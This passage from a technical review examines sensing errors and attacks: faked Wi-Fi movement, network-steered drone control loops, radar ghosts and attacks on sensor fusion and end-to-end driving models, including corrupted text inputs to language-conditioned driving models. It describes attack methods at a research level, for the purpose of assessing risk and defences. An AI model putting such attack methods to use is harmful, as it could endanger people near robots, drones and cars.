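| Attacker knows the model | 53.5% / 27.1% | 75.4% / 19.3% |
| Attacker uses a different model trained on the same data | 8.8% / 3.5% | 14.4% / 5.0% |
| One perturbation for all recordings | 59.1% / 30.3% | 72.3% / 20.5% |

The realistic limits cut success by half or more in almost every case, so studies that ignore them probably exaggerate the danger. The last row isn't directly comparable with the first two, because it uses perturbations at a single level, 10% of the signal's energy, while the first two average over levels from 0.01% to about 32%.

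Even in the realistic attacks, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes changed the data on a computer after the receiver had measured the channel, and didn't transmit anything. An attacker with that access to a real device could perhaps replace the system's final output instead. The figures also count any misidentified activity as a successful attack, although mistaking walking for boxing matters much less to a robot than mistaking a person for an empty room.

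The study concludes that models that identify people are much more resistant to attack than models that recognise activities. Part of the difference may come from the test, because any wrong answer counted as a success against activity recognition, while attacks on identification had to produce a particular wrong person, which is harder.

Training on perturbed examples helped only partly. Under a strong attack, activity-recognition models trained this way were right 36.3% of the time on laboratory data and 9.0% of the time on data from homes and offices. The simplest network was the most resistant on average, and larger networks weren't safer. This training wouldn't help against a perfect copy of the signal from real movement, because the model would be classifying that measurement correctly.

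### Moving a model to another room

Even without an attacker, a Wi-Fi model can fail because someone installs it in a different room. *From User Recognition to Activity Counting* (2026) lists differences in devices, bodies and surroundings as the three main causes. The position of the devices also matters. If a person walks so that their combined distance to the transmitter and receiver stays the same, the Doppler effect nearly disappears because the reflected path doesn't change length. The same walk can produce a strong Doppler effect in a room with a different layout.

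Measured losses in accuracy vary widely. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) tested the BeamLens system in two laboratories and a corridor. Accuracy was 91.3%, 89.5% and 89.7% when the training data included all three places, and 87.8%, 87.3% and 86.6% when it excluded the place being tested. The paper concludes that the system can move to new places without new labelled data, but three places are limited evidence for that claim.

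*Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026) used a harder test. Its models trained on data from one location and one receiver, then classified 160,500 samples from other locations and receivers. The best method based on channel state information was right 76.7% of the time, and the paper's method based on signal strength was right 50.7% of the time. These results probably differ from BeamLens's largely because BeamLens trained on data from two places before it was tested in a third.

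Kortz and colleagues' replica used the same types of device and the same layout as the victim's setup, but the classifier recognised only 46.7% of the genuine movements recorded in it, compared with 92.0% in the original room. Differences in how the attacker performed the movements may explain part of the drop. The low recognition rate explains much of the replica attack's weakness, because even a perfect copy of those recordings would have succeeded only about 47% of the time.

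Better transfer between rooms could make spoofing easier, because a model that works everywhere has to ignore the differences between rooms, including those between the attacker's replica and the victim's room. Kortz and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker doesn't need an exact copy, because a useful sensing system must accept many versions of the same event.

Calibration after installation can recover some accuracy. *FuseFi* (2025) reached about 91% to 95% accuracy for new people after learning from 5 to 10 labelled examples of each activity, although it didn't test new rooms. Collecting these examples is practical for a household, but less so for a factory with many visitors and constantly moving pallets.

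### Extra receivers, unpredictable signals and other sensors

Additional receivers make a fake harder because one panel setting has to produce the right change on every link at once. In the laboratory results, errors grew with the number of antenna pairs and frequencies, which supports this. Receivers spread around a room should help more than extra antennas in one device, because a real person would affect each link differently. The IEEE 802.11bf standard makes such a setup easier to build because it supports sensing between more than two devices (Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, 2023, *IEEE 802.11bf*). An attacker could respond with several panels, but would have to place and coordinate them all.

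Unpredictable probing signals defend against the attack only if they change the panel's effect. Randomising the transmitted data isn't enough, because the panel reflects whatever arrives, as did the device that returned a car radar's own chirps. Randomly steering the beam is more promising, since it changes how much of the signal reaches the panel and makes an earlier measurement less useful to the attacker. The system could also switch to frequencies outside the panel's band. Encrypting the channel reports would stop the eavesdropper from reading them but wouldn't stop the other four attackers. Kortz and colleagues propose these measures but did not test them against their attack.

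Controlling access to the area is a simpler defence. A factory can check the space around its sensors for unfamiliar panels more easily than a hotel or airport can.

A second kind of sensor provides evidence that doesn't depend on the Wi-Fi measurement. A panel built for 5 GHz Wi-Fi wouldn't create a false person in a camera image or in the echoes of a 60 GHz radar. An attacker would have to target both sensors, as in the joint attacks on car sensors that Geng and colleagues describe.

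The benefit of combining Wi-Fi sensing with radar depends on how the machine combines them, as with radar and cameras in a car. If a robot stops only when both sensors detect a person, a Wi-Fi model that fails in a new room can cancel a correct radar warning. With the accuracy measured so far, Wi-Fi sensing, like ultra-wideband tags, is better suited to slowing a robot early than to deciding that an area is empty.

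## Drones steered by the mobile network that senses them

Mobile operators have base stations across most cities, and researchers have proposed using them to steer drones. A base station would track a drone by its radio echo, software at the station would choose the drone's course, and the station would transmit the command to the drone. Engineers have tested the tracking outdoors, but the complete control loop appears to have been run only in simulation.

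The proposal could let drones fly precisely without good navigation sensors of their own, but it would also make losing the radio link more dangerous. An ordinary drone calculates its position on board, so it can usually keep flying for a while if the link fails. A drone steered entirely by the network would lose its position measurements and its commands at once.

### Tracking drones from real base stations

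A small drone reflects very little of a radio signal. *Closed-Loop Integrated Sensing, Communication, and Control for Efficient Drone Flight* simulates a drone with a radar cross-section of 0.01 m², one-seventeenth that of the reflector used to represent a person in safety radar tests.

Meng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in a Haystack*, used a commercial Huawei base station in Shanghai to track a drone up to 1 km away. The area included apartment blocks, factories, overpasses and a river. The station reported an average of 168 false points per frame, and in one typical frame only one point came from the drone. Some false points came from buildings and trees, which can appear to move when they vibrate. Others came from signals that bounced between vehicles and walls, or from echoes that the antenna assigned to the wrong direction.

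The researchers removed the false points in stages. They divided the airspace into cubes with 40 m sides, recorded the usual background in each, and discarded points that resembled it. The software then grouped the remaining points into objects and checked whether each object moved continuously and at a speed that matched its Doppler reading. These steps left 2.58 false objects per frame. A neural network that examined six frames at a time cut the number to 0.04.

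The complete system detected the drone 94.4% of the time, with an average position error of 4.9 m. This is a good result for a city, but it isn't yet good enough for steering. The system reported 0.04 false objects per frame, or about 225 an hour at one frame every 0.64 seconds. The average may also understate the true position error, because any detection more than 10 m from the drone counted as a false alarm.

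The missed detections came in clusters. Tracks had gaps of 50 to 100 m where tall buildings blocked the signal or where the drone flew at a right angle to the line of sight, so that its echo had almost no Doppler shift. A drone flying at 10 m/s crosses such a gap in 5 to 10 seconds. If the last speed estimate before the gap was wrong by 1 m/s, the predicted position would be off by up to 10 m by the end.

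*MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey, lists other field tests by companies. One system used existing 5G base stations to track a drone, a car and a pedestrian at once, with a maximum tracking distance of 1.43 km. Another test, at 26 GHz, tracked a drone to within a metre, and a third detected 91.2% of its targets. The survey concludes that these trials confirm the technology's feasibility. The results support that conclusion for tracking, but the drone in the three-target test flew at only 3 m/s across a test field, where conditions are much easier than between buildings.

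### What 3GPP has specified

3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has studied many uses of sensing, including tracing the flight paths of drones, tracking automated vehicles in factories and helping cars to manoeuvre. So far, though, the specification for the network's architecture covers only the detection and tracking of objects in the air, according to *What the work is for*, an online guide to 3GPP documents. *TR 38.765* (2026), a 3GPP draft from February, says that existing specifications include no built-in way to detect objects that aren't connected to the network.

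The 3GPP specification *Integrated Sensing and Communication* contains the performance requirements. It has four categories for detecting and tracking objects such as drones, people and vehicles.

| Category | Horizontal accuracy | Maximum delay | Time between updates | Missed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 1 s | 1 s | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 m | 1 s | 0.2 s | 0.1–5% | 5% |
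| 3 | 1 m | 0.1–5 s, depending on use | 0.05–1 s | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 0.1–5 s | 0.1 s | 1% | 3% |

Meng and colleagues' system comes close to category 1. Its missed-detection rate was slightly more than 5%, and its false positive rate was 2% in a 15-minute test without a drone. But its neural network uses almost four seconds of data, so it would probably exceed the one-second limit on delay when a new drone appears.

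These requirements suit monitoring airspace better than steering drones. If each update counts as a separate test, a category 1 system may report 72 false objects an hour in an empty area. Delay can also matter more than accuracy. At 15 m/s, a drone travels 1.5 m in a tenth of a second, three times the position error that category 4 allows. Software can correct for this movement while the drone flies straight, but not if a gust has just pushed it sideways.

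The accuracy figures apply to 95% of measurements, or 99% for public safety uses in category 4, and the specification doesn't limit the error in the rest. It also doesn't require a protection level or a timely warning that a particular position is unreliable. Operators may tell customers the expected quality of sensing in an area, but a drone needs to be able to reject a single bad measurement.

Simulations have produced lower false alarm rates. *Integrated Sensing and Communication in 3GPP* (2026) describes a system of three cooperating sites that raised no false alarms in 1,024 simulated scenes without drones. As the paper points out, this doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The true rate could be as high as 0.29% at 95% confidence, or about ten false alarms an hour at one scan a second.

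3GPP's older requirements for drone traffic call for the network to deliver a change of route in less than 500 milliseconds, according to iTecSpec's *Requirements for Remote Identification of UAS*. That is fast enough for a drone that steers itself along the new route, but the closed-loop model sends a new command every 100 milliseconds.

### A model of the complete loop

The closed-loop model, published in March 2026, describes one base station and one drone. Let x be the drone's position and velocity now, and x′ their values a tenth of a second later. Then

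x′ = Ax + δBu + w

The matrix A describes how the drone moves without a command, keeping its velocity while its position changes accordingly. The command u is an acceleration, and B converts it into changes in position and velocity. The term w represents random disturbances such as wind. The variable δ is 1 if the command arrives and 0 if it is lost, in which case the drone coasts.

The station calculates the command from its estimate of the drone's state, which may be wrong. It compares the estimate with the planned position and velocity, r, and multiplies the difference by a gain, K, which determines how strongly the drone corrects. If e is the error in the estimate, the equation becomes

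x′ = (A − δBK)x + δBKr − δBKe + w

Each command that arrives corrects the drone's deviation but also adds the effect of the sensing error e. If the estimate is 1 m too far east, for example, the error adds a westward push. When a command is lost, the sensing error has no effect in that slot, but the drone's deviation goes uncorrected.

The loop is stable if the average squared deviation stays bounded. Suppose a fraction ε of commands is lost. The change in the squared deviations from one slot to the next depends on the matrix

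M = (1 − ε)(A − BK)⊗(A − BK) + ε(A⊗A)

The first term covers slots when the command arrives, and the second covers slots when the drone coasts. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which makes each matrix act on squared deviations instead of the deviations themselves. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue of M has magnitude below 1, meaning no combination of position and velocity errors grows on average.

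With the paper's settings, the loop is stable as long as fewer than 50.55% of commands are lost. This limit depends on the controller's gain. Solving the paper's equations with these settings gives a gain that turns a position error of 1 m into a commanded acceleration of about 66 m/s², nearly seven times gravity. Few drones could accelerate this hard, but the model sets no limit on acceleration. A gentler controller would tolerate more lost commands but correct errors more slowly.

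### Sharing the radio signal

The station has to divide its signal among sensing, commands and ordinary data. Although a radio signal can in principle serve several purposes at once, the model assigns each narrow frequency band to only one, so a larger share for sensing leaves less for commands unless the station cuts the data traffic.

A larger sensing share gradually reduces the position error, with little benefit beyond about 10%. If the command share falls below 4.03%, the station can't deliver enough commands within each slot and the control loop becomes unstable. Above about 7%, a larger command share hardly helps. If data traffic takes 80% of the signal, sensing 14% and commands 6%, raising the sensing share to 16% at the expense of commands would improve the measurements slightly but leave only 4% for commands, which would make the loop unstable.

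A station could also free some of its signal by measuring less often, but at one update a second, a drone flying at 15 m/s would travel 15 m between measurements.

The researchers simulated flights of 500 seconds within 1 km of the station and compared four ways of steering.

| Steering method | Average distance from the planned path |
|---|---|
| Preset commands without feedback | 57.8 m |
| Feedback from satellite positioning | 2.36 m |
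| Network sensing, with shares chosen as if every command arrived | About 120 km |
| Network sensing, with shares chosen to allow for lost commands | 0.41 m |

The 120 km figure means the loop had lost control completely, since a real drone would have crashed or left the area long before. This is the study's most useful result because it shows that a design that seems sound in theory can fail when some commands don't arrive. In the successful design, sensing and commands each took 20% of the signal and data took 60%.

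### When measurements are lost

The model assumes that the station measures the drone in every slot, but the gaps in the Shanghai tracks show that this is unrealistic. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli et al., 2004) studies how many measurements a Kalman filter can lose before its expected error grows without limit.

In the simplest case, a single quantity grows by a factor a in each step unless something corrects it. The tilt of a drone whose stabiliser has failed behaves roughly like this. Each missed measurement multiplies the variance of the estimate by about a², because the uncertainty grows along with the quantity itself. If each measurement arrives with probability p, the expected variance stays bounded only if

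(1 − p)a² < 1, or p > 1 − 1/a²

More than 31% of the measurements must arrive when a = 1.2, and more than 75% when a = 2. If only 70% arrive in the second case, the average growth factor is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the expected variance increases without limit even though most measurements get through.

For systems with several linked quantities, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only upper and lower limits for the critical probability. Mo and Sinopoli calculated the exact value for most such systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

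An average may not reflect what happens on a particular flight. With a = 2 and 70% of measurements arriving at ten per second, a run of at least five losses occurs about once a minute. Five losses in a row increase the variance roughly a thousandfold, so the typical error grows about 32-fold. Most of the time, though, the estimate is good. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) therefore studies the probability that the estimated error stays below a chosen limit. This is a better measure for a drone near a building, because a single large error can cause a crash.

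Losses in bursts are worse than the same number spread out evenly, because the error keeps growing until the next measurement arrives. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, a later paper with the same main title, analysed a link that switches at random between a good and a bad state. On such a link, the chance of recovering from an outage can matter more than the overall arrival rate. Suppose 90% of measurements arrive overall, but once the link fails, each further measurement has only a 20% chance of getting through. With a = 1.2, the expected variance grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15 at each step of an outage. The variance therefore has no upper limit, even though 90% is far above the 31% that is enough when losses are independent.

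The drone in the closed-loop model is a milder case. A coasting drone has a growth factor of 1, so the formula requires only that some measurements arrive for the error to stay bounded. But the position error still grows throughout an outage, and it can become large enough for the drone to hit a building even when the formula classifies the loop as stable.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The closed-loop model's most optimistic assumption is that the measurement error equals the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest error any unbiased method could achieve with a given signal and noise level. In the successful design, this bound was about 6 cm. The sensing share had a bandwidth of only 2 MHz, which by the earlier radar formula can separate two objects only if they are at least 75 m apart. A station can locate a single object much more precisely than that if its echo is strong and nothing else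 reflects nearby, but in a city, many other surfaces reflect the signal.

The Shanghai trial's average error of 4.9 m was almost 80 times the bound, even with a more elaborate antenna. In the simulation, the drone's distance from its path rose roughly in proportion to the sensing error, so an error of several metres would probably remove the network's advantage over satellite positioning. The simulation also assumed that the network had the best measurements theory allows, while the satellite receiver had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction.

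The model also assumes a clear line of sight between the station and the drone, and it calculates the 4.03% threshold from the average signal strength along the flight. A drone could have a strong signal on average but lose nearly every command while behind a tower. Losing the line of sight would also weaken the echo, so sensing and control could fail at the same time.

The paper also leaves out the delay from sensing and calculation, on the grounds that a few milliseconds are negligible beside a control interval of about a second. But the simulation uses an interval of a tenth of a second, and the Shanghai station delivered a new frame only every 0.64 seconds. At that rate, the controller would send about six commands for each new measurement.

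Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Wireless*, make stronger assumptions. Their station strengthens its signal when the drone is far off course and saves power when it is close to its path. In simulation, the drone recovered from a disturbance faster than with a fixed signal. The study assumes a clear line of sight, perfect knowledge of the radio channel at every moment and negligible delay, with a new command every millisecond. The researchers acknowledge that their stability results depend on the last two conditions.

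The channel changes quickly when a drone moves. At the study's frequency of 3.5 GHz, a drone flying at 15 m/s travels one wavelength in about 6 milliseconds, so the station's information about the channel soon becomes outdated. Delay would do more damage, because one of the errors in the simulated system grows by 8% per millisecond without correction. Meng and colleagues' software needs about 38 milliseconds to process a frame, and in that time the error would grow to about 19 times its original size.

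The design also relies on the estimate of how far the drone is off course. If a false echo makes an off-course drone appear to be on its path, the station could reduce the signal when the drone needs it most. A reflecting panel like the one used to fake human movement might produce such an echo, although nobody appears to have tested this on a drone.

### What an AI planner adds

Agentic designs give software more freedom to decide how the network senses and steers the drone. *Active Inference-Enabled Agentic Closed-Loop ISAC with Long-Horizon Planning* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses the drone's next acceleration and the bandwidth for the next measurement. The planner uses a learned map of how accurately the station can locate the drone in different places, so it can use more bandwidth where reception is poor. In simulation, it balanced accuracy, control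 effort and bandwidth better than simpler strategies did.

When the software plans ahead, however, it looks up the accuracy at the drone's intended position, not its actual one. If the wind blows the drone behind a building, the map may still predict a good measurement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Empowered Wireless Sensor Networking for 6G Closed-Loop Controls*, Lei, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a related task, dividing bandwidth among several sensors that guide a robot. That study was also a simulation.

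A language model could add a higher level of planning. If an operator asked for a bridge inspection that avoids a school, the model could set a route, a required accuracy and a priority for each drone. *Agent-Native Wireless Communications* (Liu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this kind, which interpret goals, change network settings through authorised interfaces and check the results.

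Liu and colleagues propose that such an agent should change a network function only if it can finish both its reasoning and its checks within the time that function allows. If a language model takes two seconds to answer, the closed-loop model goes through 20 control slots in that time and a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 30 m. That is too slow for aiming the radio beam, assigning frequencies to each transmission, stabilising the drone or avoiding a sudden obstacle. Liu and colleagues suggest combining a fast control loop on the device with slower loops for planning and memory.

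An agent might spend a minute deciding to move 2% of the signal from commands to data, but if this takes the command share below its threshold, the drones start to drift within a fraction of a second. Fixed limits that the agent can't change would prevent this particular mistake. Liu and colleagues also propose testing changes in a digital twin, a software copy of the network, before applying them, but this helps only if the copy is accurate. *Semantic Communication for Rate-Limited Closed-Loop Distributed Communication-Sensing-Control Systems* (Pan, Özçelikkale and colleagues, 2025) notes that a mismatch between the copy and reality can distort the estimated state that the controller acts on.

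There is little evidence yet about how well these agents work. *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked representative studies against nine criteria, including whether the agent achieved its goal, whether its calls to other software succeeded and how quickly it recovered from problems. No study reported on more than one or two. A lower average tracking error in simulation doesn't show what an agent would do after misunderstanding an instruction or receiving a false position.

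### One fault and many drones

When one network steers many drones, they can all lose control at once. Suppose each of 30 drones has its own control system, which is out of service 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, two particular drones are both without control only 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If one base station steers all 30 and is out of service just as often, they all lose control together for almost nine hours a year.

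A measurement fault can be harder to notice than an outage. If a station's antenna points one degree away from its recorded direction, every drone 500 m away appears about 9 m to one side of its true position. All the positions rotate together, so a check of the distances between drones would find nothing wrong. The drones could still hit buildings, or other drones that a neighbouring station is tracking correctly.

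Heavy network traffic could have a similar effect. 3GPP requires networks to be able to prioritise between communication and sensing, and to switch sensing on or off according to load. In the closed-loop simulation, tracking errors rose sharply when data demand exceeded about 35 megabits per second. A crowd uploading videos from a stadium could therefore degrade control of nearby drones unless the operator reserved capacity for sensing and commands.

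Li and colleagues warn that a compromised drone or vehicle could supply false sensing data to a model that many machines use, potentially causing errors across the whole system. An agent that manages several stations could also cause widespread errors by accident if it applied one bad setting to all of them. Applying each change to one station and checking the result before changing the others would limit the damage.

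Each drone also needs a fallback that works without the network, such as its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and enough software to land safely. If 30 drones lose the network at once and all fly back to the same depot, they need a way to avoid one another. Separate landing sites or preassigned altitudes would help, but the operator has to program them into the drones before the network fails.

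## What decides whether a sensing error causes harm

The same error of a few metres can make a car brake in front of a truck, stop a robot harmlessly or have no effect. The table compares the seven cases by what, if anything, kept the error from causing an injury.

| Case | Measurement | Error | Time from error to harm | Independent check | Fallback | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
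| Airliner's radio altimeter | Height | Faulty reading treated as valid | About 2 minutes | Second altimeter, not compared | Crew climbs away | Accident |
| Satellite positioning | Position of a ship or car | Spoofing | Minutes (ship), up to 2 minutes (car) | Radar and depth (ship), lidar and camera (car) | Manual navigation (ship), stop in lane (car) | Accident with inferred cause (ship), recorded drives (car) |
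| Car radar | Distance and speed of objects | False or missed object | Seconds | Camera or lidar | None that is always safe | Road tests of the radar alone |
| Safety radar | Presence of a person | Missed person | About 1 second | Usually none | Stop | Manufacturers' tests |
| Ultra-wideband tags | Worker's position | Blocked path or falsified data | About 1 second | Camera, scanner or safety radar | Stop | Laboratory |
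| Wi-Fi sensing | Presence and activity | Faked movement | No machine tested | Radar or camera | Slow down or stop | Laboratory |
| Drone steered by the network | Drone's position | Lost or wrong measurement | Seconds | Drone's own satellite receiver | Land without the network | Field tests of tracking, simulation of control |

Extra time to react helps only if a person or a program uses it to compare readings. The airliner's crew had about two minutes and the officers of the MSC Antonia probably had several, and both had other instruments that could have exposed the false reading, but the extra time did not make them safer. A controller using a safety radar has about a second, but it can stop the robot whenever a reading is in doubt, without first finding out which reading is right.

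The evidence of harm is strongest for older kinds of automation. The airliner's autothrottle followed fixed rules, and nobody has established whether an autopilot or an officer was steering the ship. None of the seven cases includes an accident that investigators traced to a learned system acting on a false radio measurement. Such systems are still fairly new, so this is only weak evidence that they are safe.

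### The same error in different traffic

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) measured which perception errors lead to collisions. The researchers ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car driving through cross traffic at a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of the runs, they altered the information the car's control software received, so the results don't depend on which sensor caused the error.

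| Error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs | Average loss of distance to the nearest vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 | 1.42 m |
| Blind strip in the field of view | 4.9 | 1.85 m |
| Objects shifted in angle | 2.5 | 1.72 m |
| False vehicle | 2.2 | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 | 1.11 m |
| Objects shifted in a straight line | 1.5 (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

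In normal runs, the car collided about 1% of the time and otherwise kept a comfortable distance, averaging 8.62 m at the closest point. Even when a vehicle went undetected, more than 90% of runs ended without a collision.

The effect of an error depended heavily on the traffic. Shifting objects 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, but the same shift to the left had no significant effect. Errors about the first crossing vehicle raised the odds sixfold, while errors about the third lowered them. A delay of 20 simulation cycles made no significant difference, but a delay of 40 tripled the odds.

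These figures come from one junction and a simple controller that looked for gaps in the traffic. The simulation recorded only the vehicles on the crossing street, so it couldn't count rear-end collisions that happen when a car brakes for a false object. On a motorway, false objects would probably be more dangerous than the table suggests.

The accident rate therefore depends on the situations in which sensing errors occur as well as on how often they occur. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines perception errors with the traffic situations a vehicle meets to estimate how often the whole vehicle fails. Suppose a car brakes hard for a radar ghost target once in 100 hours, and 5% of the time another vehicle is following too closely to stop. The braking is then dangerous once in 2,000 hours. If another vehicle is following that closely 20% of the time, the braking is dangerous once in 500 hours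 with the same radar.

### The error-propagation graph

In *SoK*, the review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace how an error passes through a vehicle's software. They draw each attack as a graph whose nodes are attacks, errors inside the software, and physical consequences such as braking or a collision. An error passes along an edge between nodes only if that edge's condition holds. Some edges start from several nodes. For example, a car may lose track of an obstacle only if its camera and its lidar both miss it.

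Each error has several attributes, most rated on three levels. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how consistently the error appears, from a single frame to every frame. Intensity is how far the error exceeds ordinary faults, and distance is how close its effect is to the vehicle. Two further attributes are whether the vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time.

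Rules determine how these attributes change along the way. For instance, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has medium continuity at best, and an error can lead to braking or a collision only if its distance is close.

The ratings are expert judgements, and the graphs contain no probabilities. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to review graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% found the treatment of uncertainty sufficient. The method is better at finding the step where an attack would fail than at estimating how often it would succeed.

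### Following a radar ghost

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when its radar reports a ghost target 40 m ahead in the next lane. The ghost appears to move forward at 12 m/s and to drift toward the car's lane at 1 m/s.

The ghost can disappear at the detection stage if its echo is too weak or consists of a single isolated point. Sensor fusion is a bigger obstacle, because in the graph for this attack the ghost gets past it only if the car relies on radar alone.

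Tracking removes ghosts that last only one frame, but it can make a flickering ghost look continuous. If a ghost appears in 60% of frames at random, the chance that it appears in ten frames in a row is only 0.6%. A tracker that keeps an object through two missed frames would keep the ghost for all ten frames 69% of the time. The same tolerance protects real cars, because an attacker would have to suppress a car's echo for more than two frames in a row to hide it.

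Prediction can make the software treat a distant ghost as an immediate threat. In 3.5 seconds, the ghost would drift 3.5 m sideways, about the width of a lane, while the car closed the gap from 40 m to 12 m. The software would therefore predict a slow vehicle cutting in just ahead. In the graph's terms, the predicted distance would be close instead of medium.

Real driving software may still filter the ghost out at this stage. Zhang and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting it and may not predict the path of a slow object at all. Apollo also relies mainly on lane markings where they are clear, so it might ignore a small sideways drift. Researchers who test an attack on a connected detector, tracker and predictor without these features may overestimate its effect.

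If the ghost passes all these stages, the car brakes. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the vehicle behind and on how soon the brakes release.

A ghost directly in front of the car can cause braking without any prediction. Zhang and colleagues consider such a ghost difficult to create with lidar, because a nearby object should return a dense pattern of points. Creating one is probably easier with radar, which returns far fewer points. In one of the spoofing experiments described earlier, a car 35 m away appeared to be 5 m away.

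### Two interpretations of the attack research

The review covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation. Researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion, so it is unclear from the review whether fusion would stop the other 55.

Published attack results overstate the danger to whole vehicles. An object that an attacker removes from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Many attacks also have to last to cause harm, and in one study in the review, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Other errors, such as misread traffic signs, cause a collision only in carefully chosen situations.

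Researchers have also rarely tested sensor fusion against attackers who plan for it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 attack studies. In 41 of them the attack altered the sensors' input, and in only six it targeted fusion itself. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences that combine sensors, often without testing them. Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack on a camera and a lidar, which produced a false object that the fusion software accepted with high confidence.

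An attacker who understands the software may not need precise control. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and its history, and the software stopped predicting its path. Delaying the lidar data by one second made the fused detector miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. These tests altered data inside a computer, so they reveal weak points in the software but don't show that an attacker could exploit them on the road.

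*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) helps explain how both conclusions can be partly right. It tested five fusion designs against eight disturbances to camera images and three to radar data. The radar disturbances had less effect, largely because these designs rely mainly on the camera and limit the influence of doubtful radar data. A false radar detection is therefore less likely to cause braking, but a camera error is more likely to affect the fused result, and the radar can do less to correct it.

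The argument that the risk is overstated is convincing if an attacker falsifies one sensor without timing the attack, but weak if the attacker waits until the other sensors are uncertain, as in the satellite spoofing attack on Apollo described earlier. Manufacturers also can't treat the small number of successful attacks on sensor fusion as evidence of safety, because so few researchers have tried.

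### Driving systems without separate stages

*SoK* leaves out end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Such a network may have no separate tracker or fusion rule that could reject a ghost. It might learn to ignore ghosts, but engineers would have trouble finding where in the network that happens.

Most of the research on these systems concerns cameras. *UniAda* (2026) caused steering errors in three end-to-end systems by making barely visible changes to camera images. The errors were 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those from the closest earlier method. *AD²* (2026) attacked the visual perception of end-to-end systems during closed-loop driving. It notes that researchers have done very little testing of this kind.

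Closed-loop tests matter because a large error in the planned path may be harmless and a small one may cause harm. *ReasonBreak* (2026) corrupted the text inputs of driving models that combine images, language and actions. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions in simulation, depending on which text was altered. In some runs, the corrupted text prevented one failure and caused another, which an average path error would not reveal.

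Radio measurements enter end-to-end driving systems mainly through the car's estimate of its own position and motion. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) added random errors to the satellite position and heading supplied to one such system, UniAD, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 4 m for position and 0.5 to 10 degrees for heading. In tests that also covered motion blur, a method that adapts the network while it runs recovered 57.5% to 72.1% of the lost path accuracy at the three mildest of five levels. Random errors are a much easier test than spoofing, because a spoofed position can be wrong in the same direction for minutes. There is little evidence yet on how end-to-end systems respond to radar ghosts or lasting position errors.

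### Shared causes of failure

Two sensors are much safer than one only if they rarely fail together. Suppose each gives a dangerously wrong result in one situation out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one situation out of 100 million. But if a fraction β of each sensor's errors comes from a cause that affects both, the chance that both are wrong is

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

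where p is the chance that one sensor is wrong. If only 1% of the errors are shared, P is about one in a million, a hundred times the independent figure. The number of independent sensors, n, that would give the same protection follows from pⁿ = P. With 1% of errors shared, two sensors are worth 1.5. With 10% shared, they are worth 1.25.

Safety arguments for automated cars have relied on different sensing systems making independent errors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) aims for no more than one accident per billion hours caused by sensing mistakes or other faults, and its argument assumes that the systems' errors are nearly independent. The paper raises the objection that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. It analyses missed objects and false detections separately, which partly answers the objection if fog makes the camera miss objects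 but makes the lidar report objects that aren't there.

Causes other than weather can also affect more than one sensor at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify faults in cameras, lidar and radar by origin. Several of these faults can affect all three, including dirt on the sensor covers, vibration that shifts the sensors relative to one another, wrong timestamps and lost data. Faults can also combine. For example, if the radar's timing is wrong while reflections delay some of its echoes, one object may appear twice.

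Sensors that measure different things can still depend on the same source:

- **Satellite clock.** If a car uses satellite time to timestamp both its radar and its lidar data, a false time signal can shift both by the same amount. The two sensors then agree with each other, but both place a moving object where it was earlier.
- **Antenna site.** Two radio systems on one mast may use different frequencies but share a power supply and the same blind spots.
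- **Map.** A car may find its position by matching lidar data to a map, then check it by comparing the camera's view of the lane with the same map. If the map itself is misaligned, both methods can confirm the same wrong position.
- **Training data.** If engineers train the camera and radar networks on the same drives, neither network has learned from situations missing from those drives, such as a truck lying on its side.

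*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested whether separate neural networks make independent errors. It found that engineers can't assume they do, even when the networks use different sources of data. The experiments used simple images, including three-dimensional digits viewed from different directions, so they don't show how strongly the errors of real cameras and radars are linked.

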